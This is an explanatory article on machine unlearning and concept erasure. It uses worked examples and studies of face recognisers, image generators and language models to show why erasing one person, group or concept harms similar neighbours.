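# Collateral damage to similar people and groups when a model is made to forget one

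## What is being erased, and what counts as a neighbour?

Erasure is any change to a trained model meant to stop it recognising, producing or describing a chosen thing. Research on erasure goes by several names, including machine unlearning, concept erasure and model editing. The target is the thing to be erased, which may be a person, a demographic group or a concept. A retained entity is anything the altered model should still handle as before, and collateral damage is any loss of performance on retained entities that the erasure causes. For instance, an image generator altered to stop drawing cats may also draw tigers less well.

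Models store similar things in overlapping ways, so a change aimed at one tends to affect the others. How far the change spreads, and which people it affects when the targets are people, depends on which things the model represents similarly.

### Why people erase things, and why they rarely retrain

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) traces the interest to Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and to California's consumer privacy statute, though how far such laws apply to a trained model is a separate legal question. Companies already take requests. Anyone, with or without an account, can ask OpenAI to keep personal details out of ChatGPT's answers if the details are inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, according to the company's *Right to be forgotten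 and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) lists copyright and safety alongside privacy as reasons to make a model forget. Rights-holders want their works out of models, and developers want models that cannot explain how to make explosives or pathogens. Image generators can also produce pictures of real people without their consent, so *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026), a benchmark for erasure methods, includes celebrities among its targets.

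The most direct way to make a model forget something is to delete the relevant data and train the model again, but this usually takes too much computing. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts retraining Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, at more than 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 17 years on a single one. Retraining can also give poor results. Although its developers had trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on cleaned data, it still produced explicit images, and it drew ordinary subjects less well than earlier versions. Researchers do retrain models that are small enough, mainly to provide a baseline for methods that avoid retraining. *FAME* (2025), a test in which language models must forget fictional actors, compares each such method with a model retrained without those actors.

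Deleting someone's photographs and retraining a face recogniser would leave that person recognisable, however much money was spent on retraining. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on 100,000 people and tested it on 1,000 others who were not in the training data. At a setting that lets through one false match in 10,000, it still matched 91 per cent of the pairs of photographs that showed the same person. Much unlearning research aims for a model statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data. Öztürk and colleagues instead want the chosen people to become unmatchable while everyone else stays matchable. Erasure is also judged by behaviour, and succeeds when the model stops doing something, whatever a retrained model would have done.

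### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image, a word or a person, and similar things usually get similar lists. Real embeddings are long (512 numbers in the recogniser just described), but two numbers are enough to show the idea and can be drawn as an arrow on paper.

Suppose a model represents "cat" by the arrow (0.8, 0.6), "tiger" by (0.6, 0.8) and "bicycle" by (−0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For arrows of length 1, it equals the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

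- cat and tiger: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- cat and bicycle: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle, meaning their directions are unrelated. A neighbour is an entity other than the target whose embedding lies close to the target's. If the target is cat, tiger is a neighbour but bicycle is not.

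Similarity scores cannot be compared across models, so which groups are close to each other can only be judged by ranking scores within one model. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) measured similarity in CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared embedding space. Young women had a similarity of 0.945 to old women and 0.885 to young men. In the recogniser of Öztürk and colleagues, example pairs showing the same person on different occasions scored only 0.62 to 0.74. A score of 0.885 would be very high in that recogniser, but in CLIP it belongs to the more distant of the two groups compared with young women.

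### Three kinds of model

A face recogniser turns each photograph into an embedding and reports a match when the cosine similarity of two embeddings reaches a threshold. Its operators set the threshold according to how many false matches they will tolerate. To erase a person, engineers alter the model until photographs of that person taken on separate occasions no longer match. Collateral damage occurs if the change also stops the model from matching two photographs of someone else, or causes it to match photographs of two different people.

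A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A text encoder converts the user's prompt into an embedding, which steers each step through cross-attention. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes one matrix that turns the embedding into a "key" and another that turns it into a "value". Each region of the emerging picture has a "query", and the better the query fits the key, the more the value shapes that region. Many erasure methods rewrite only these two matrices. Because the model uses the same matrices for every prompt, a change made for one phrase can affect all the others.

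A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Given "The author of Hamlet is", it continues with "William Shakespeare" because training has adjusted its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that continuation likely. The model has no separate record of Shakespeare to delete. OpenAI similarly explains that ChatGPT may produce details about real people when their information appears many times on the public internet. Some methods try to remove such knowledge, while knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model states a different fact about a subject.

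### Anchors, retain sets and baselines

An erasure method needs to know what the model should do in place of the erased behaviour. Many methods redirect the target to a replacement, the anchor. *SELECT* (2025) puts the general recipe as a sum to make as small as possible, which in words reads:

(gap between the new model's response to the target and the old model's response to the anchor) + λ × (gap between the new and old models' responses to everything else)

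The number λ sets how much weight preservation gets relative to removal. Anchors vary between papers even for the same targets. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) redirects the actor Adam Driver to "a man" and the actress Anne Hathaway to "a woman", whereas *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) redirects both to "celebrity".

Nobody can list everything a model should keep, so an erasure method relies on a retain set, the examples it uses during erasure to preserve other behaviour. An entity that should be kept but is missing from the retain set has no direct protection, though it may survive if it happens to lie close to something in the set.

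Measuring damage also requires a baseline, which is the unaltered model's performance on the same test. *Set You Straight* (2025) reports that, after 100 celebrities were erased from Stable Diffusion, a detector recognised the right person in 88 per cent of portraits of 100 retained celebrities. The unaltered model scored 94 per cent, so the loss is about 6 points rather than 12. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) likewise compares each of six language models made to forget biology with its own error before the change. Baselines matter still more in comparisons between demographic groups, because a model that already served one group badly will still do so after an erasure that harmed nobody.

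### Three targets and four kinds of neighbour

When the target is a person, everyone else in that person's demographic group is a retained entity. When the target is the group itself, as when Haruna and colleagues make CLIP stop applying the label "young woman", its members are part of what is being erased, but the model still receives their photographs and has to give them some other label. A concept can be an object, an artist's style or a whole subject such as biology, and its boundaries are often vague. Someone who erases "cat" presumably wants "kitten" gone too, but wants to keep "lion".

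Neighbours can be related to the target in different ways, including by appearance. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) pairs cat with tiger because they look alike, and Van Gogh with Cézanne because their painting styles are similar. Among people, a neighbour in a face embedding is someone whose face the embedding places close to the target's, whether or not a human observer would see a resemblance.

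Concepts can be neighbours in meaning without looking alike. Amara and colleagues test sun and moon, which are neighbours because people often mention them together.

A shared name can be enough to make two people neighbours. *Set You Straight* lists John Wayne among the celebrities to erase and John Lennon among those to keep, and singles out Lennon as hard to preserve because of the shared first name. Lu and colleagues describe the same problem with Paul Walker and other Pauls. Shared names also cause collateral damage outside erasure, when a filter blocks a model's output without changing its weights. In early December 2024, ChatGPT broke off whenever users asked it to write "David Mayer", as Cuthbertson reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024). OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. 404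 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* noted that nobody could tell which David Mayer the block concerned, so it affected all of them.

The last kind of neighbour belongs to the same demographic group as the target, or to a similar one. Young women, for example, share a gender with old women and an age group with young men. In the CLIP figures above, groups that share a gender are closer together than groups that share an age.

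Two concepts can be similar in one way and not in others. The phrase "a naked mole rat in a burrow" is close to "nudity" in vocabulary because of the word "naked", but the two have almost nothing else in common. Wójcik and colleagues found that their method, when set to erase nudity, sometimes changed pictures of the mole rat and of nude-coloured lipstick. They attribute this to suppression that partly follows keywords. Cats and tigers look alike, but their names have no word in common. Which kind of similarity matters depends on the model. A face recogniser never receives a name, so erasing John Wayne from it would not affect John Lennon unless their faces are alike.

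Researchers do not always measure closeness in the model they alter. Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the five concepts most similar to each target and compared them with concepts picked at random. For cat, dog is a similar concept and bicycle a random one. Amara and colleagues drew their neighbours from language models and from ImageNet, a catalogue of labelled pictures, then had people check them. Such lists are reasonable, but they are based on judgements of similarity, so a listed neighbour may be unharmed because it was never close to the target in the embedding.

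### Two questions that are easy to merge

Whether similar entities lose more than dissimilar ones is a separate question from whether some demographic groups lose more than others, even though a face model often represents people in the same group similarly. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a face model retains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and each erasure makes five look-alikes of the target's own sex unrecognisable and harms nobody else. If engineers erase ten men and ten women, 50 retained men and 50 retained women become unrecognisable, which is 5 per cent of each group. If they erase two men and eighteen women, the shares are 1 per cent of men and 9 per cent of women. If they erase ten of each, but women's faces are packed more tightly in the embedding so that each erased woman affects ten others, the shares are 5 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women. In all three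 cases similarity alone determines which individuals are harmed, but the harm to each group also depends on who is erased and how crowded the embedding is.

An erasure can also harm groups unequally when similarity plays no part. Suppose it lowers every genuine match score by 0.05 and the threshold is 0.40. People whose photographs used to match at 0.60 still match, at 0.55. People who used to match at 0.43 fall to 0.38, and the recogniser starts to reject them. If one group has more members just above the threshold, more of its members will be newly rejected.

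In the study by Haruna and colleagues, erasing "young woman" leaves three groups: old women, young men and old men. Each is both a demographic category and a single point at some distance from the target, so the same three results have to be used to study the effects of both category and distance. A difference between the results for old women and young men could come from their distances from the target, or from how well CLIP labelled each group before the erasure.

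Wei and colleagues measure the two separately. They compare similar concepts with random ones, and then compare pictures of "a person" with pictures made from prompts that name a gender or an ethnicity. The second comparison detects a shift in whom the generator draws by default. That default could shift even if the generator still drew every named person as well as before, and the generator could get worse at drawing particular Black or Asian people without any shift in the default.

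## Why does removing one thing disturb what lies near it?

The main erasure methods subtract a direction from a model's embeddings, recalculate a weight matrix with a formula, or keep training the model until the target is gone. In all three, a change aimed at the target also affects other things, by an amount that depends on an inner product. The inner product of two vectors, or lists of numbers, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When both vectors have length 1, it equals their cosine similarity.

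### Subtracting a direction

Suppose the target's embedding is t and a neighbour's is n, both arrows of length 1, with cosine similarity c. The neighbour's arrow then has two parts: a stretch of length c along t, and a remainder at a right angle to t. Projection deletes the stretch along t:

n′ = n − c t

By Pythagoras' theorem, the remainder has length √(1 − c²).

| Similarity to the target (c) | Length left after projection |
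|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 |
| 0.9 | 0.436 |

Removing the direction of one entity barely shortens the embedding of an almost unrelated entity, but it shortens a close neighbour's by more than half. In CLIP, even young women and young men have a similarity of 0.885, so removing the raw direction of one group would more than halve the length of the other's embedding.

AdaVD, a method for making image generators forget a target, is described in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026). It acts on the "values" that cross-attention computes from the prompt. It subtracts the part of each value that lies along the target's value, and a gate limits the subtraction to values that resemble the target's. Upman and colleagues argue that the target's direction also carries structure that other things share. The direction for one celebrity, for instance, includes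 whatever the model uses to draw faces in general. Subtracting that direction removes some of this shared structure too, so they compute a corrected direction.

Shortening the arrows does not necessarily make them harder to tell apart. Suppose two neighbours, n₁ and n₂, have similarities c₁ and c₂ to the target t. The difference between them is n₁ − n₂ before the projection and n₁ − n₂ − (c₁ − c₂)t after it. The projection removes only the part of the difference that lies along t, so the squared distance between them falls by (c₁ − c₂)². This is a drop of 0.16 for similarities of 0.9 and 0.5. If both similarities are 0.9, the distance does not change, even though each arrow loses more than half its length. A classifier trained afresh on the projected embeddings could still separate those two.

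A model rarely gets a new classifier after unlearning, so the layers after the altered one usually keep weights that were fitted to the old embeddings. Suppose a fixed classifier scores an embedding by its inner product with a list of weights w. Removing the target's direction t then lowers a neighbour's score by c × (w·t), where c is the neighbour's similarity to the target and w·t is how heavily the classifier weights the target's direction.

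The arrows used earlier for cat (0.8, 0.6), tiger (0.6, 0.8) and bicycle (−0.6, 0.8) give an extreme case. Tiger has a similarity of 0.96 to cat, so removing the cat direction changes the tiger arrow to (−0.168, 0.224). The new arrow has length 0.28 and points in the same direction as bicycle. A classifier that compares it with the old arrows now scores it 0.08 for tiger and 0.28 for bicycle. Two dimensions exaggerate the problem, because only one line remains once the cat direction is gone. An embedding of 512 numbers has many more directions left that can distinguish a tiger.

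A face recogniser compares angles and ignores length, so projection affects it by changing angles, not by shrinking vectors. If two photographs have similarity s to each other and each has similarity c to the target, their similarity after projection is (s − c²) / (1 − c²). Suppose two photographs of the same person score 0.70. After projection they score 0.697 if c is 0.1, 0.60 if c is 0.5, and 0.41 if c is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.65, the recogniser would stop matching the two photographs in the last two cases, even though a c of 0.5 is only a moderate resemblance to the target.

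Scores between different people drop too. At c = 0.5, two people who used to score 0.10 against each other now score −0.20, so the gap between genuine and false pairs has widened from 0.60 to 0.80. The information needed to recognise these people is still there, and they fail only because the threshold has not changed. Lowering it would allow them to be recognised again, but it would also allow more false matches among people unlike the target, whose scores have hardly changed.

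### What LEACE proves, and what it leaves open

Erasing an attribute such as gender requires finding the directions that carry it. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves which directions must be removed. A linear classifier computes its scores as weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding. The paper proves that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding. "Better" here covers all convex losses, which include the usual measures of error in training. An equivalent condition is that no number in the embedding covaries with the attribute.

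Many transformations meet this condition. *LEACE* gives the formula for the one that changes the embeddings least on average among those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this transformation removes at most one direction when the attribute has two groups.

The smallest possible change can still be large for a correlated concept. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers: gender g (+1 for women, −1 for men) and profession p (+1 for nurses, −1 for everyone else). Half the people are women, half are nurses, and 80 per cent of the nurses are women, which makes the correlation 0.6. The formula sets the gender number to zero and replaces p with p − 0.6g:

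- female nurses fall from 1 to 0.4
- male nurses rise from 1 to 1.6
- men who are not nurses rise from −1 to −0.4
- women who are not nurses fall from −1 to −1.6

Women and men now both average zero, as the theorem requires. A classifier that labels anyone above 0.5 a nurse was perfectly accurate before, but it now misses every female nurse while still identifying every male one. Moving the cut-off to zero would make it perfectly accurate again.

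Gender has not disappeared either, since among nurses it can be read perfectly from the remaining number. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* formally distinguishes hiding an attribute across the whole population from hiding it within each category of the task. The paper also points out that a linear score can still rank people by group when the groups' averages are equal. In the example, a randomly chosen woman outranks a randomly chosen man 64 per cent of the time.

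An experiment in *LEACE* shows milder versions of both effects. A classifier predicted people's professions from embeddings of their short biographies, produced by the language model BERT. Erasing gender from the embeddings lowered its accuracy from 79.3 per cent to 77.3 per cent. Refitting the classifier to the altered embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, so part of the loss came from the mismatch between the old classifier and the new embeddings. The erasure also reduced the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession, from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting raised it to 0.158. Removing gender from the averages left enough related information for a new classifier to treat the groups differently.

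The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but the later layers of a neural network are nonlinear. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

The choice of direction can matter far more than the number of directions removed. In another experiment, *LEACE* removed information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, SAL, also removes all linear information about parts of speech but does not adjust for correlations between features, and it raised the error to 3.24. Some increase is expected, since predicting text depends on grammar.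 But both methods hide parts of speech from linear classifiers, so SAL's additional damage is avoidable with a better transformation.

### Recalculating a weight matrix

Other methods leave the incoming embeddings alone and change what a layer does with them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a widely used form of knowledge editing. ROME treats a matrix W in one of a language model's middle layers as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject. Multiplying it by W gives another list, the value, from which later layers draw facts about the subject. To make the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, ROME works out a value v that would produce that answer and then changes the matrix:

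W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C records how the entries of keys vary together across a sample of Wikipedia text. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so kᵀC⁻¹k is a single number. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, as intended. For any other key k′ the result is:

W′k′ = Wk′ + share × (v − Wk), where share = (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every other subject therefore receives a share of the same correction, though that share may be zero or negative. A subject with a share of 0.9 gets nine-tenths of the push towards Paris.

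For example, suppose the edited key k is (2, 1) and the first entry tends to be large in all keys, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ divides the first entry by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, so C⁻¹k is (0.5, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.

| Other key | Cosine similarity to (2, 1) | Calculation | Share of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.60 | (2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1) / 2 | 0 |
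| (0, 1) | 0.45 | (0 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 2 | 0.5 |

The key with the higher cosine similarity receives none of the edit, because what it shares with the edited key is common to most keys. The other key shares something rarer and receives half the edit. Ordinary cosine similarity can therefore rank neighbours in the wrong order, and a study that uses it may miss a relationship that accounting for C would reveal.

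In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the same share and measured it between 128 subjects in every layer of 11 language models. Most shares were close to zero, but a few were very large. In larger models, more of the shares were near zero. Editing one subject should therefore barely affect most others but change a few substantially.

The poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky were an extreme pair, with a share above 0.95 in the first layer of four models. Hu and colleagues report that if an edit to that layer changes Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model also gives French for Bukovsky. They attribute such overlaps to related knowledge, since both men were native Russian speakers. Spelling may be a simpler explanation. ROME takes its key at the last token (word fragment) of a name, and in the first layer that token has been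 combined only slightly with the ones before it. Both surnames end in "ovsky", and another pair with a very high share, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", ends in the same digit. ROME normally edits a middle layer, where the neighbours may be different.

After many edits, the disturbance to a retained subject is the sum of all the corrections, each multiplied by its own share. Corrections that point in different directions may partly cancel. But if engineers redirect many similar people to the same anchor, the corrections are likely to push a shared neighbour in the same direction.

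In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied five editing methods to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Facts meant to stay the same changed more often when their keys lay closer to the edited key or in a denser region, and the link with density was clearer. The edits compared also differed in other ways, so the study shows only a correlation.

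Image generators can be edited with closely related algebra. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that rewrites the key and value matrices of cross-attention. As usual, the method has an anchor and a retain set, and it minimizes the sum of the squared gaps (hence "least squares"). *Empty SPACE* adds a general penalty on changing the matrix, which also ensures that the formula has a solution.

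Let A be the matrix that combines the penalty with the retain set. For a single target with embedding c, the least-squares solution gives any embedding c′ this share of the intended change:

share = (c′ᵀA⁻¹c) / (1 + cᵀA⁻¹c)

The top line has the same form as in ROME, with A in place of C. The extra 1 appears because ROME forces the target to its new value, whereas this formula strikes a compromise between erasing and preserving. The retain set enters through A, and its effect shows up when cat is the target and the penalty has a weight of 1:

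| Retain set | Cat (target) | Tiger | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50% | 48% | 0% |
| Tiger, with a weight of 10 | 14% | 8% | −21% |

Protecting the tiger works, but it also leaves the cat mostly intact because the two lie so close together. It also pushes the bicycle, which had nothing in common with the cat, away from the anchor. To avoid the tiger, the formula has to make the edit in another direction, and in two dimensions that direction also affects the bicycle. Real embeddings have more dimensions, so the edit has more directions available. When Gandikota and colleagues erased artists' styles, including other artists in the retain set also reduced interference with artists who were in neither the retain set nor the list to erase. They warn that without a retain set, an edit that makes doctors female may also make teachers female.

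*Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit for edits to these matrices. The proof assumes that the embeddings of retained concepts form clusters that spread equally in every direction. The expected squared change for a retained concept is then the sum of two terms. The first depends on where the clusters lie. The second is the spread of the clusters multiplied by the squared size of the edit, and it does not depend on the concept's distance from the target. A strong edit would therefore disturb all retained concepts to some extent, and those near the target more. Real clusters probably do not spread equally in every direction, and a concept that never varies along the edited direction would escape this disturbance. The theorem also covers only the change inside one layer, which may not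 be visible in the picture.

### Training the target away

Many methods train the model further instead of calculating the final weights with a formula. Training uses a loss, which measures the model's error on an example, and its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient to reduce the loss, while gradient ascent, the simplest way to erase an example, moves them along the gradient to increase it.

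If g_f is the gradient for the example to be forgotten and η is the step size, one step adds η × g_f to the weights. For a small step, the loss on another example with gradient g_q changes by approximately

η × (g_q · g_f)

To first order, ignoring the curvature of the loss, the other example gets worse if the two examples' gradients point in similar directions, improves if they point in opposite directions, and stays about the same if they are at a right angle.

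In a linear model, each example's gradient is its embedding multiplied by its error (and a constant). The inner product of two gradients is then the inner product of the embeddings multiplied by both errors. So similarity matters here too, but the signs of the errors determine whether a neighbour gets worse or better.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out what is left after averaging over these signs. Their first result concerns linear regression, with normally distributed features and noise, more examples than features, and one deleted example. They compare the model after gradient ascent with a model retrained without that example. For a retained example with embedding x_q and a deleted example with embedding x_f, the expected extra squared error is

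(x_q · x_f)² × K × σ²

plus a remainder that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and K is the same for all retained examples. The inner product appears squared because the first-order gains and losses almost cancel on average, which leaves the second-order effect. A retained example with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.3.

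K depends on how long the ascent runs. For an embedding of length 1, it equals ((1 + 2η)ᵀ − 1)², where the exponent T is the number of steps. With η = 0.05, K is about 2.5 after 10 steps and about 33 after 20. Doubling the steps from 10 to 20 therefore makes the damage to every neighbour about 13 times worse, so comparisons between methods need to match how thoroughly each one erased the target.

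Another common method trains the model on random labels for the examples to be forgotten. Dolgova and Stich analyse it for logistic regression with at least as many features as examples and weights that fit the training data exactly. When weight shrinkage has little effect, the disturbance at a retained example depends on how much of its embedding lies in the directions spanned by the forgotten examples. If the random labelling continues indefinitely with some shrinkage, the model drifts towards answering 50–50 on everything, including examples far from the forgotten ones.

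The usual remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time. Dolgova and Stich prove that, in the same setting, if the retain set contains every retained example and the shrinkage tends to zero, the model ends up agreeing with the retrained one on all of those examples. The two may still disagree on new examples, because any part of a new embedding that lies in the forgotten directions can produce an error. For example, a face recogniser might pass a test on a retained person's stored photographs but fail on a photograph taken the next day.

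These proofs treat the embeddings as fixed, but training a deep network changes them, so Dolgova and Stich also tested deep image classifiers. In one test, they made a network trained on 100 classes of objects forget half of its training pictures of couches. After gradient ascent, accuracy on all the retained training pictures was 98.6 per cent, against 99.9 per cent for a retrained network. This overall average barely reflected the damage to the couches that the network was supposed to keep, on which accuracy was 66.6 per cent, against 99.7 per cent for the retrained network.

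The retained couches had the same label as the forgotten ones, so that comparison alone cannot separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the shared label. In a more informative test with handwritten digits, a network made to forget the digit 9 lost more accuracy on the other digits the closer they lay to 9 in the embedding. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, where retained examples near the forgotten material are more vulnerable.

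The evidence on gradients in language models is more mixed. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients of an edited fact and those of other facts. When the edit should have changed another fact, the similarity predicted well whether it did, with correlations as high as 0.85. For facts that should have stayed the same, they found no significant correlation. Huang and colleagues likewise found that a measure of how facts move together in the weights was only weakly associated with unwanted changes, while closeness between keys predicted them better. Both studies used editing methods that rewrite selected layers, so gradient similarity may not describe the changes those methods make.

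### Predictions to test

If these mechanisms operate in real models, loss should rise with similarity to the target, measured in the layer that the method changes, and rise faster at high similarity. Strong erasure may also cause some loss far from the target, so a small decline among unrelated entities would be consistent with this prediction. Equal losses at all distances would count against it if the test was sensitive enough to detect a difference.

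The damage should also depend on the direction removed. Erasing the same person with a different anchor changes the correction v − Wk, and therefore how neighbours go wrong. Removing a random direction of the same size should do much less harm. If it does as much harm, the damage comes from general disruption of the model and has little to do with similarity.

Finally, adding a neighbour to the retain set should protect it, though more reliably on the examples in the set than on new ones. The edit may then disturb entities outside the set instead, or erase the target less completely. If a retain set contains many members of one demographic group and few of another, the model should lose more knowledge of the second group, even if both are equally close to the target.

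## Which other faces suffer when a face model forgets a person?

Face models allow a direct test of whether forgetting one person degrades performance on look-alikes (the target's neighbours in a face embedding) more than on other people, because the embedding already measures who resembles whom. Most researchers have reported only averages over everyone the model should still handle. On average, performance often holds up well for people in the retain set and tends to drop more for people outside it. The one study that compared look-alikes with random people found much worse performance on the look-alikes, but much of that gap may come from photographs of one person filed under two names.

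### Pushing one person's photographs apart

Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, chose ten people and trained a recogniser to push the embeddings of each one's photographs apart. The dispersion loss takes pairs of photographs of the same person and averages

max(0, m + cosine similarity of the pair)

With m set to 0.2, a pair with a similarity of 0.6 has a loss of 0.8. The loss reaches zero at a similarity of −0.2, and training then stops pushing the pair apart. In a variant called hard dispersion, each photograph moves away only from the most similar other photograph of the same person.

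Zakharov used no retain set and then tested the recogniser on other people. The recogniser ranked a gallery by similarity to a given photograph, and its score (mean average precision) was higher when the right person's photographs came near the top. In a gallery with 75,000 added photographs of strangers, hard dispersion lowered the average score from 70.1 to 67.0 per cent.

In a second experiment, Zakharov again erased ten people but used about 145 photographs of each instead of 15. The score for other people fell much further, to 57.3 per cent. The erasure was also more thorough, with the score for the erased people falling to 1.5 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent in the first experiment. This fits the theory of gradient ascent, under which a stronger erasure should do more damage, although Zakharov also used larger training batches the second time.

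The measured damage depends heavily on the test. In *CURE*, Shivam, Najafzadeh and colleagues (2025) made a recogniser forget 1,222 randomly chosen people out of 10,572. Its accuracy at naming the remaining 9,350 fell from 87.1 to 47.3 per cent, but its accuracy on LFW, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, fell only from 98.0 to 97.1 per cent. Comparing two photographs is much easier than choosing among thousands of names, so accuracy on LFW can stay high even when the embedding has changed a lot.

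### People inside and outside the retain set

Öztürk and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland ran the largest test. They made the recogniser described earlier forget 1,000 people, and in a separate run 5,000, none of whom had been in its training data. During each run, they kept training it on the 100,000 people it had originally learned from, who formed the retain set. They then tested it on 1,000 people from the retain set and 1,000 outsiders, who were neither in the training data nor on the list to forget.

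They compared Zakharov's two losses with three of their own:

- Centroid push moves each photograph away from the average of that person's photographs.
- Extended CosFace treats every photograph of a forgotten person as if it showed a different person. (CosFace is a standard loss for training recognisers.)
- The orthonormal frame gives each photograph its own fixed destination, chosen in advance to lie nearly at a right angle to the other destinations and to the retained people.

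One-to-one matching barely got worse. When hard dispersion was used to forget 1,000 people, the match rate stayed at 100 per cent for people in the retain set and fell from 98.8 to 98.0 per cent for outsiders, at a threshold that lets through one false match in 10,000.

Identification is more demanding than a one-to-one check. The system has to find the right person in a gallery of about 53,000, with a score above the threshold. At the strict setting, only one in 10,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery may produce a match. Each search involves about 53,000 comparisons, so the setting allows roughly one false match in 530 million comparisons, which requires a much higher threshold. People whose photographs match comfortably in a one-to-one check may therefore not be identified.

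The table gives the percentage of searches that identified the right person at this setting.

| Method | Retain set, 1,000 forgotten | Outsiders, 1,000 forgotten | Retain set, 5,000 forgotten | Outsiders, 5,000 forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 90.2 | 74.4 | 90.0 | 74.1 |
| Dispersion | 94.6 | 62.2 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Hard dispersion | 93.3 | 64.9 | 91.2 | 58.0 |
| Centroid push | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 62.3 |
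| Extended CosFace | 95.1 | 68.3 | 92.5 | 60.8 |
| Orthonormal frame | 69.4 | 55.3 | 44.7 | 29.5 |

When hard dispersion was used to forget 1,000 people, members of the retain set gained about 3 points while outsiders lost 9.5. Anyone who checked only the retain set would have concluded that forgetting had improved the recogniser.

The gain probably comes from the additional training. Under both dispersion losses and extended CosFace, photographs of the same retained person became more consistently similar. One genuine pair in a thousand scored below 0.291 before the change, and afterwards that cutoff was at least 0.339. Öztürk and colleagues do not mention holding back any photographs of these people, so the test may have used photographs the model was trained on.

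It is less clear why the model got worse on outsiders. Forgetting may have caused the damage, but extra training on the same 100,000 people might have caused it alone, by making the model fit those people more closely and everyone else less well. Öztürk and colleagues report no control model that received the same extra training with nobody to forget.

Some of their results point to the extra training. At a looser setting, which allows a false hit in one search in 100, the unaltered model identified 88.9 per cent of outsiders. Using any of five methods to forget 1,000 people lowered this to between 82 and 85 per cent. One of the five, NegGrad+, applies gradient ascent to the forgotten people while training on the retain set. It barely erased them, since most of their photographs still matched, but it lowered the rate for outsiders as much as the methods that succeeded.

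Other results suggest that the forgetting itself also affects outsiders. Under hard dispersion, raising the number of forgotten people from 1,000 to 5,000 cut the identification of outsiders further, from 64.9 to 58.0 per cent. The choice of loss also made a large difference in ViT-B, a recogniser of a different design. Identification of outsiders there fell from 70.2 to 59.7 per cent under hard dispersion, but only to 69.9 under the orthonormal frame. Hard dispersion also lowered identification of the retain set in that model, from 100 to 87.5 per cent, so being in the retain set does not guarantee protection.

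These results don't show whether look-alikes fared worse, because Öztürk and colleagues give one average for all 1,000 outsiders and don't separate out those who closely resembled a forgotten person.

### How forgetting one person can hide another

According to Öztürk and colleagues, a retained person can become unidentifiable either because the threshold rises or because the scores between that person's own photographs spread out until some fall below it.

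If forgotten people start to match strangers, the operator has to raise the match threshold to keep false hits at one search in 10,000. The forgotten people's entries are still in the gallery, so a search for someone who is not in it may now return a high score for one of them. Retained people whose scores fall below the new threshold then go unmatched, even if their own embeddings have not changed.

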